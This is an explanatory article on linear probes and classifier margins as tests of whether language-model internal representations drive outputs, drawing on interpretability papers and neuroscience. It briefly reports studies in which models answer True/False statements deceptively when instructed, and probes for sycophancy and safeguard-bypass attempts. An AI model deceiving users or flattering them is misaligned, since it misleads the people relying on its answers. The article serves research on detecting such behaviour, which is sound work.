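# Using classifier margins to test whether internal representations drive model outputs

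## What does it mean to read a representation, and to show it is used?

Probing tests what information a neural network holds internally. A researcher records the numbers inside the network as it processes many inputs, then trains a small separate classifier to predict some property of those inputs from the numbers alone, such as whether a sentence is true, whether a request is dangerous, or whether a passage describes pain. If the classifier succeeds, the property is readable from the network's internal state, but the network may not rely on it when it answers. One family of tests for whether it does measures how far each internal state lies from the classifier's boundary between two classes, called the margin, and checks whether this distance predicts the network's choices and hesitations. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers applied it to recordings of brain activity. In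 language models, it needs support from experiments that alter the internal state and record the effect on the output.

True/False questions are a simple case. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to label short statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" True or False. One prompt told the models to be truthful, another told them to answer incorrectly, and a third gave neither instruction. On plain affirmative statements, the models mostly followed the instructions. Llama answered correctly 97% of the time under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Under all three prompts, a linear classifier trained on the models' activations just before the answer predicted which answer the prompt called for. It did best near layer 14 in Llama and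 layer 21 in Gemma, well before the final layer of either model.

### Activations, logits and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position for one input. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 entries, so each is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

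Each layer adds to the activation it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum after attention has added its output. The attention module (Attn) mainly moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. At layer 14 it equals the original token vector plus everything that fourteen layers have added. An early layer's output therefore stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

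After the last layer, a final linear map converts the activation at the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token. In the True/False task, only the logits for "True" and "False" matter much. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares probes with models' Yes/No answers to questions about cause and effect, treats the probe and this final map as two readouts of the same run, and the two can disagree.

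A linear probe for the True/False task has the form

$$P(\mathrm{True} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is an activation, $w$ holds one weight per entry, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples, while the network itself stays unchanged. The points at which the probe gives both answers equal probability form a flat surface, the decision boundary.

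A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can fit its training examples by luck, so researchers test it on examples left out of training. Long and colleagues trained on 5,000 statements, tuned on 1,000 and tested on another 5,000. They also left whole topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, out of training in turn, so that a probe could not score well just by learning which words go with which answer. Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the choice of cut-off. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a truth probe for Gemma at layer 20, and it separated true from false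 statements under the deceptive prompt with an AUROC of 0.98.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to follow what happens between a network's input and output. They found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, and they attributed this to the last layer, where training requires the classes to be separable. Probing then spread through language research, and Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method and its growing list of limitations in *Probing Classifiers*.

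### Three claims

Someone with a near-perfect probe might draw three different conclusions. The first is that the information is present, meaning a classifier can recover it from activations on new inputs. The second is that the network uses the information, meaning the output would change if the information changed and everything else stayed fixed. The third is that the network represents the property itself, meaning the activation tracks truth, for example, rather than another feature that happens to accompany truth in the test sentences.

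Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria, under which an activation pattern must carry information about a property and the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent, because a theory of representation should explain failures as well as successes. The 2025 paper drops this requirement, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success on a particular task.

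High accuracy is direct evidence only that the information is present. The researcher chose $w$ to fit the labels, so it may not correspond to anything in the network. Later layers may read a different direction or ignore the information. A higher accuracy also doesn't mean that a property plays a larger role. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered the speaker's identity from the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They point out that we can't tell from these two numbers which property shapes the activations more.

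### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Even showing that information is present in a representation takes care, because a powerful enough classifier can learn the task by itself. If the activations preserve the identity of each word, a flexible probe with plenty of training data can learn almost any labelling of words, including a meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the random tags contain no grammar, a probe can only memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (which they call selectivity)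 of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points even though its accuracy on the real task was almost the same.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task gives a word like "love" a single fixed tag, noun or verb, whereas real grammar depends on context. The best solution to the control is therefore a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than as an absolute correction to a probe's accuracy.

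The basic idea adapts well to newer problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states lead to success, using states from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between individual states and success. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

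A different baseline is a classifier trained only on the words of the input. It usually uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both the text classifier and always guessing the most common class. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy. Chance was 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%. But a TF-IDF classifier got 54.6%, so word counts alone could achieve most of the probe's accuracy.

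The baseline explains much more for some concepts than for others. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports text-only scores between 0.84 and 0.97, which are 0.01 to 0.08 below those of the activation probes. Toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards have distinctive vocabularies, and in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) word patterns alone reach 0.90 to 0.98. Sentiment is harder to detect by counting words, since "not bad" is praise, and an activation-based method scored 0.97 on it while the word counter scored 0.83. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that its probe did much better than word statistics.

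A model may still represent a concept even if a classifier trained on its activations does no better than one trained on the text. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about any property of the text than the text itself does. But they can put that information in a form that a simple classifier reads easily. The lexical baseline measures how easily a simple classifier can already read it from the text.

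### Truth, or something that travels with it

In the True/False case, accuracy alone cannot show whether a probe is reading the truth of the statement or the word the model is about to output. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the answer the model should give is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe that predicts the answer turns it into a probe for truth. The activation could therefore encode either one, and the probe's accuracy would be the same.

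A truth probe might also be detecting plausibility instead of truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between whether a statement is true and the probability that LLaMA-2 models assign to it. For statements of the form "The Spanish word X means Y", the correlation was 0.95. With "not" inserted it was −0.89, because a model assigns high probability to the familiar pairing even when the sentence denies it. They then trained probes on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did well on some datasets where plausibility and truth coincide, but fell below chance on others where they differ, so the better truth probes must have been detecting something besides plausibility. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

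Some datasets make it impossible to tell which property a probe is detecting. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and it reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout. When they subtracted whatever the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that the separation is entirely due to format. That conclusion requires source and reasoning type to vary independently, and here they match perfectly. Subtracting what the source predicts therefore also removes any difference between reasoning types, so the probe had to fall to chance whether or not the model distinguishes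 them. The safer conclusion is that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence that the probe had detected reasoning type.

A held-out test from the same dataset will not expose such a correlate, since the correlate is there too, but data from another source may. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe for harmful requests to Gemma-3-4b-it that scored 98.8% on the kind of data it was trained on and 7.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests.

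### From presence to use

A model's mistakes are the obvious place to look for unused information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) collects trials in which a model picked the wrong item from about fifty candidates. A probe on the final layer still identified the right item 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The paper presents this as evidence that the information was present but not used.

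*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows why that inference needs another step. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the final activation, $S$ the logits of the candidates and $\hat{Z}$ the answer with the top logit. Each is computed from the one before, and computation can lose information about $Z$ but cannot create it, so

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

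where $H$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains. Suppose the logit for class zero is always 5, and the logit for class one is 4 when class one is correct and 1 when it is not. The model says "zero" every time. A probe on $R$ can be right on every error, but so can anyone who looks at the logits. The information got all the way to the output scores and lost only at the final choice.

Observation alone does not show that a model uses a representation, so researchers intervene on its activations. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to an activation during a run. In the Yes/No experiments of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), adding a truth direction is meant to push the answer to a false statement towards Yes. Ablation removes a component, direction or feature from an activation, and in the same experiments it should change the answer to a true statement from Yes to No. Patching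 replaces an activation with the one recorded on another input. For example, Marks and Tegmark took activations from a sentence that places Toronto in Canada and inserted them into a run on a sentence that places Chicago in Canada.

Ablation gives mixed results in the True/False case. Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole truth direction from Gemma's activations at layer 20, and 18.1% of the answers flipped. They also split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that decomposes an activation into many directions, few of them active at once. Removing sixteen random features flipped 0.7% of answers. Removing the sixteen features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.8%, and removing sixteen that were aligned with the probe and also had a strong local effect on the True and False logits flipped 12.1%. The direction therefore affects the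 output, but a feature's weight in the probe is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Most answers stayed the same even when the whole direction was removed, so the model may rely mainly on something else, or it may hold the same information in several places. The experiment covers only one model and one layer.

Other papers report similar results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, but the effect of interventions was concentrated around layer 5. In a small experiment on Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy. Ablating the probe's direction restored the correct word in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, whereas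 ablating a direction tied to the false word restored it in 11.

Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments also show that how well a direction classifies statements as true or false doesn't determine how much it affects the model's output. They scored each direction by how far it moved the model's answer to a false statement, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in TRUE as it is for a true statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, they compared two probes trained on the same sentences about cities and about equally accurate on the test statements. The logistic regression probe scored 0.13, while the difference between the average true and average false activations scored 0.77. A direction built the same way as the second probe, but from likely and unlikely nonfactual text, scored 0.70 despite being a poor classifier of truth, perhaps because the test used Spanish translations,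 where truth and probability almost coincide.

There are two ways to test whether a model uses a representation. One is to leave the model unchanged and check whether it answers more decisively when its activation lies farther from the probe's boundary, which would mean that the probe margin predicts behaviour. The other is to change the representation and check whether the behaviour changes too.

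## What is a margin, and how is it measured?

The probe margin is the signed distance from an activation to a linear probe's decision boundary. For an activation $h$ and a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the probe's score is $w \cdot h + b$, which is zero on the boundary. The shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to $w$, and each unit of movement along it changes the score by $\|w\|$, the length of the weight vector. The distance is therefore

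$$m_{\mathrm{probe}}(h) = \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\|w\|}$$

The sign shows which side of the boundary the activation is on.

For an activation with only two entries, $h = (3, 1)$, and a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, the score is $6 - 1 - 1 = 4$. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{5}$, so the margin is $4/\sqrt{5} = 1.79$. The nearest point on the boundary is $(1.4, 1.8)$. If we multiply $w$ and $b$ by ten, the score rises to 40 but the margin stays at 1.79, because $\|w\|$ also grows tenfold. The two probes classify every activation identically, but the first gives this activation a probability of 0.98 and the second almost exactly 1. A probe's probability therefore depends on how large its weights grew during training, and dividing the score by $\|w\|$ removes that dependence.

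The output margin measures the network's own preference between two answers, A and B. It is the difference between their logits, $z_A - z_B$. A language model gives each token a probability proportional to $e^z$, so if we consider only these two answers,

$$P(A \mid A \text{ or } B) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

An output margin of 0 means A and B are equally likely, and a margin of 0.8 means A has 69% of their combined probability. The formula excludes all other tokens, so a model that gives A 69% and B 31% has the same output margin as one that gives them 0.69% and 0.31% and assigns the remaining 99% to other tokens.

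The output margin is the score of a linear classifier whose weights were learned during the model's own training. Each logit is the dot product of the final activation and the token's vector, so $z_A - z_B$ is the dot product of the final activation and the difference between the vectors for A and B. Unlike the probe margin, the output margin is not normalized, because the raw difference determines the choice probability. Margin tests compare the output margin with a probe margin, often from a middle layer.

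Research on image classifiers uses a third quantity, the input margin, which is the smallest change to the input that flips the answer. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it as

$$d_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \hat{y}(x + \delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$ and $\delta$ is a change to the pixels. Computing it exactly is infeasible for deep networks. Researchers instead search for a nearby image that gets a different answer, and the distance to that image is an upper bound. The input margin can be small even when the probe margin is large, because a tiny change in the pixels may move the activation a long way. It also suits images better than text, where the smallest possible change is a whole token.

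### Distance depends on the metric

In calculating the margin of 1.79, we counted a step of one unit the same in every direction. Suppose that across the dataset the first entry of $h$ has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A step of one unit is then half a standard deviation in the first entry and a full one in the second. To measure distance in standard deviations, we replace $\|w\|$ with $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This gives $\sqrt{4 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 1} = \sqrt{17}$, so the margin for the same activation and probe falls to $4/\sqrt{17} = 0.97$.

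For a single two-class probe, switching to a metric of this kind divides every margin by the same constant, so the order of the activations and the margins' correlation with the model's behaviour stay the same. The choice of metric matters when we compare different probes. For example, a second probe with $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0.5$ gives our activation a margin of 1.5 under both metrics. The activation is closer to the second probe's boundary by ordinary distance (1.5 against 1.79), but closer to the first probe's boundary in standard deviations (0.97 against 1.5). Comparisons between layers or between models have the same problem.

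Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the general rule. If we change the coordinates of the activations by stretching or skewing the space, we can adjust $w$ and $b$ to keep every score the same, but only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve distances. Training a probe with the usual penalty on large squared weights also makes the result depend on the coordinates, because the same procedure would find a different boundary in a stretched space. At some places in a transformer, the model does not determine a fixed notion of distance. Inside an attention module, we could double every query vector and halve every key vector without changing any output, because the module multiplies queries and keys together, but the distances between queries would double. This particular change does not affect the residual stream.

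*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes one way to choose a metric, using an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors that fixes lengths and angles. Training does not determine the inner product, because if $\lambda$ is the final activation and $\gamma$ is a token's output vector, we can replace $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and every probability stays the same. The paper therefore requires concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular. Language and gender are such a pair, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The paper calls these concepts causally separable, and calls an inner product that makes all such pairs perpendicular a causal inner product.

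To find one, they assume that knowing one concept of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary gives no information about a causally separable one. Whether a random word is French, for example, should not predict whether it refers to a man. This assumption narrows the options to a family with one free parameter per dimension. They have no principle for choosing within the family, and take the simplest member:

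$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. For a probe on the final activation, this metric changes the length of $w$ to $\sqrt{w^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} w}$. If the output vectors in our example had variances 4 and 1, that length would be $\sqrt{2}$ and the margin would be 2.83. The margin grows under this metric, whereas it shrank when we scaled by the variance of the activations, because this metric uses the inverse of a covariance and takes that covariance from the output vectors instead of the activations.

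Park and colleagues tested their choice on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For all but one, the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen" lined up much better than differences between random words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms. Adding the male-to-female direction to the final activation after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In a similar experiment, adding this direction did not change the choice between "King" and "king".

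The near-perpendicular directions are weak support for this metric. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis from a follow-up paper on Gemma-2B and found the same pattern for categories filled with random words, and even for random, untrained output vectors. This happens because dividing out the covariance spreads vectors evenly, and almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The analysis also found words for joy to be unrelated to sadness, although one would expect the two to point in opposite directions. The steering results are better evidence, since they don't depend on angles between concepts.

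The method is also limited to binary concepts that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to contrasts between languages, which fit this requirement, but truthfulness has no obvious list of word pairs. Park and colleagues also leave intermediate layers to future work, though truth probes tend to do best there.

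### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Near the boundary, a small change in the activation can flip the classification, so a small margin is a natural measure of ambiguity. But it doesn't show where the ambiguity comes from. In the example, the activations $(0.5, 0)$ and $(50, 99)$ both score exactly zero. The contributions in the first are small, while in the second two large contributions, 100 and −99, nearly cancel. Similarly, a truth probe could give a margin near zero both to a sentence with conflicting cues and to one that makes no claim.

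An activation can have a large margin even when it is far from all the training data, because the score keeps growing as the activation moves away from the boundary. If every training activation in our example lay within 5 units of the origin, $(30, 10)$ would be far outside that range. But its margin would be $49/\sqrt{5} = 21.9$, and the probe would assign it a probability of almost 1.

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) combines two distances in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, one to the decision boundaries and one to the convex hull of the training examples (the set of all their weighted averages). An image inside the hull of its class and far from any boundary is unambiguous. An image outside the hull and close to a boundary resembles no training example, and its classification could easily flip. The distance to the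 hull matters most for an image far from both the hull and the boundaries, because the margin alone would make it look like a clear case.

The hull holds a lot of information about the classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Yousefzadeh assigned each test image to the class with the nearest hull and got 94.40% right, compared with 94.37% for the network's own output. Checking only whether an activation lies inside the hull would be much less useful in a language model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains that a random point in a high-dimensional space almost always falls outside the hull of the others unless there are enormously many of them. With 4,096 dimensions, nearly every new activation might count as unfamiliar, so a test has to measure how far each activation is from the hull.

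Margins are also an unreliable guide to how well a network handles new data. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) measured margins at several depths in image classifiers and found that large margins often did not correlate strongly with performance on new images. Margins predicted performance better when Mouton searched for the boundary only along the data's main directions of variation.

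### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector $w_i$ and a score $f_i$ for each class, and every pair of classes has its own boundary. The margin of an activation in class $i$ is the distance to the nearest one:

$$m(h) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

A common shortcut is the logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores. Ngnawé and colleagues show that it is proportional to the true distance when all the weight vectors are equally far apart. Otherwise, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose the scores are 5, 4 and 3, with $\|w_1 - w_2\| = 1$ and $\|w_1 - w_3\| = 4$. The boundary with the second class is 1 unit away, but the boundary with the third is only 0.5 units away. Changing the metric can also change which boundary is nearest, so it can change how activations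 rank by distance, which cannot happen with two classes.

If the boundary is curved, the distance has no such simple formula. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by dividing the gap between the top two scores by the length of the gap's gradient, which is how fast the gap changes in the steepest direction. This standard approximation treats the boundary as flat near the activation, so it becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

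### Margin consistency

Since input margins are expensive to estimate, Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the logit margin could replace them. They define a model as margin-consistent if the two quantities always rank inputs in the same order:

$$d_{\mathrm{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\mathrm{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\mathrm{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\mathrm{out}}(x_2)$$

where $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the logit margin. They prove that this is exactly the condition for using the logit margin to detect fragile answers. In a margin-consistent model, for any size of disturbance, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the inputs that such a disturbance can flip from those it cannot. In any other model, no cut-off works for at least one size.

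Real models are consistent only to a degree, which the Kendall rank correlation measures. This is the share of input pairs that the input margin and the logit margin rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was calculated using estimated input margins of 10,000 test images for a range of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100. It was strong for most models and reached 0.86. If there are no ties, this means that the two margins ranked 93% of pairs in the same order. Two CIFAR-10 models had a much weaker correlation, and their logit margins were correspondingly worse at detecting fragile answers.

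All of these models had been specially trained to resist small disturbances. Without this training, nearly every image lies close to a boundary, so the input margin differs little between images. The result also concerns a classifier's own outputs rather than a probe's, so it does not show whether probe margins in language models track the evidence in a text.

### Different probes on the same activations

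A probe margin depends on the probe as well as the activation, and equally accurate probes can put their boundaries in different places. Gemou and colleagues froze networks already trained on images, text or both, then repeatedly trained linear classifiers on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. They then moved each activation towards the next most likely class, within a fixed distance and number of steps, and recorded how often the classification flipped. For film reviews processed by the language model BERT, accuracy was the same to two decimal places across the classifiers, but the flip rate varied by 33 percentage points. For one combination of image and text models, the flip rate varied by 59 points while accuracy varied by 2. At the other extreme, the flip rate for one set of chest X-ray classifiers varied by only 6 points.

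Some of this variation probably comes from stopping training early. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which it would reach from any starting point if training ran long enough. The penalty also moves the boundary. When Gemou and colleagues varied its strength, the average distance to the boundary shifted while accuracy hardly changed.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show how much the penalty can change a probe's direction. They trained two regression probes to predict people's birth years from activations at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts. One had no penalty, and the other was a ridge probe, which penalises large squared weights. A regression probe predicts a number, but a cut-off such as 1950 turns it into a classifier with a boundary at right angles to $w$. As a reference, the researchers found a third direction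 by directly optimising its effect on the model's answer. The ridge probe lay 26.3° from this reference and the unpenalised probe 84.7°. The unpenalised probe fitted the training data better, but interventions along its direction had practically no effect on the answer.

The reason is visible in the formula for the weights. Along each principal component $v$ of the activations (one of a set of uncorrelated directions of variation), the probe's weight is

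$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance with the birth year, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.3, while another has variance 0.01 and a chance covariance of 0.005. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.3 and 0.5, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With $\lambda/n = 1$, they become 0.15 and about 0.005.

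Testing on new data revealed the problem with the unpenalised probe in Llama, where its error rate rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. The problem did not show up this way in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The unpenalised probe's error on new data was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet intervening along the unpenalised probe's directions still had virtually no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the strength of the penalty by the effect of interventions rather than by accuracy. Their theory covers probes that predict continuous quantities, and they leave the extension to logistic probes, which most studies use, to later work.

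## Why did neuroscientists expect margins to predict behaviour?

Neuroscientists took the idea from signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Suppose a person has to say whether a dim or a bright lamp has just flashed. The same lamp produces a slightly different internal signal $x$ each time, so the signals from each lamp form a bell-shaped distribution, and the two distributions overlap. The person answers "bright" if $x$ exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion, and "dim" otherwise. How well anyone can do this depends on how far apart the distributions are:

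$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{bright}} - \mu_{\mathrm{dim}}}{\sigma}$$

The two $\mu$ values are the average signals and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which is the same for both lamps in the usual version of the theory. If the lamps are equally likely, the best criterion $c$ lies halfway between the averages. The person then gets 31% of flashes wrong when $d'$ is 1 and 16% wrong when it is 2.

A single signal also carries stronger evidence the farther it lies from the criterion. The logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is

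$$\log \frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{bright})}{p(x \mid \mathrm{dim})} = d' \cdot \frac{x - c}{\sigma}$$

With $d' = 2$, a signal 0.1 standard deviations above the criterion gives a log ratio of 0.2, which means a 55% chance that the lamp was the bright one. A signal 1.5 standard deviations above it gives a log ratio of 3 and a 95% chance. Errors therefore come mostly from signals near the criterion.

Signal detection theory alone does not predict how long a decision takes. Distance-to-bound models add the assumption that people decide more slowly when the evidence is poor. Since evidence is poorest near the criterion, reaction times should fall as distance from it grows.

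### The same rule in a classifier

When psychologists developed the theory, they could not observe the internal signal. Ritchie and Carlson (2016) argue in *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* that classifiers trained on brain recordings can be used to estimate it, because a standard classifier has the same structure as the observer in the theory.

The classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Like a probe, it treats each recorded pattern of brain activity $h$ as a point in space, and it assumes that the patterns from classes A and B form two bell-shaped clouds with different centres, $m_A$ and $m_B$, but the same covariance $\Sigma$. For a new pattern, it compares the two likelihoods:

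$$\log \frac{p(h \mid A)}{p(h \mid B)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h - m_A)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - m_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h - m_B)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - m_B)$$

Both halves contain the term $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$ with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is the score of a linear probe, $w \cdot h + b$, with

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(m_A - m_B), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (m_A + m_B)$$

This score reduces each pattern to a single number. Within each class the scores follow a bell curve, and the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

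$$d' = \sqrt{(m_A - m_B)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (m_A - m_B)}$$

For example, if the centres are at $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$, with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, then $w = (1, 2)$ and $b = 0$. The two centres score 4 and −4, the standard deviation of the scores within each class is $\sqrt{8}$, and $d'$ is $8/\sqrt{8} = 2.83$. The classifier's boundary corresponds to the criterion, and the probe margin to a signal's distance from the criterion.

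Ritchie and Carlson conclude that if a brain region supplies the evidence for a decision, people should tend to respond faster when its activity is farther from the LDA boundary. This requires that the brain combine the activity roughly linearly and that the classifier's boundary lie close to the observer's own, although LDA learns its boundary from the researcher's labels, not anyone's choices. A missing correlation between distance and reaction time therefore doesn't show that the brain ignores the information. As Ritchie and Carlson point out, people may instead categorise an object by comparing it with remembered examples, which doesn't require a straight boundary.

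### From distance to time

Models of evidence accumulation explain why decisions take longer when the evidence is weak. In the sequential probability ratio test, the observer samples evidence repeatedly and keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios. The observer chooses A when the total reaches an upper threshold and B when it reaches a lower one. If the thresholds are 3 and −3, and we ignore noise, the total reaches the upper threshold after 15 samples when each adds 0.2, and after 3 samples when each adds 1. Weaker evidence also leads to more errors, because noise is more likely to carry the total to the wrong threshold.

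Researchers connected this model with brain recordings by letting the distance from the classifier's boundary set the rate of accumulation. The running total starts at zero, which corresponds to the boundary, and moves towards a threshold faster for objects farther from the boundary. A single pass through a language model has no comparable reaction time, so tests on language models need a substitute.

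*Reaction time for object categorization is predicted by representational distance* (Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues, 2014) ran such a simulation with distances from human brain recordings. The simulated decision times correlated positively with people's reaction times. But the simulation turns larger distances into faster decisions by design, so this result follows from the correlation between distance and reaction time. It shows that the two models are compatible, but doesn't separately support the idea that the brain accumulates evidence in this way.

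### Animals, objects and reaction times

The 2014 study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from an earlier experiment, in which people looked at 92 pictures of human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects and artefacts. fMRI measures blood oxygen in small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. Carlson and colleagues trained LDA to separate animate from inanimate objects using activity in inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. They then asked other people to judge, as quickly as possible, whether each object was animate. The farther an object's activity pattern lay from the boundary, the faster these people answered on average.

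Because the brain data and the reaction times came from different people, the correlation cannot be due to momentary changes in one person's attention. It reflects something about the pictures that affects brain activity and speed in similar ways across people. Using different people also means that the activity in the scanner did not cause the reaction times, so any causal claim must assume that similar activity occurred in the people who made the judgements.

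In *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015) asked when the relationship appears. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head and tracks brain activity much more closely in time than fMRI. They analysed data from 29 people who viewed pictures of 24 objects, half of them animate, with a small letter in the middle of each picture. In some blocks people judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. In the animacy task, the average reaction time was 469 milliseconds (ms) and accuracy was 91.8%.

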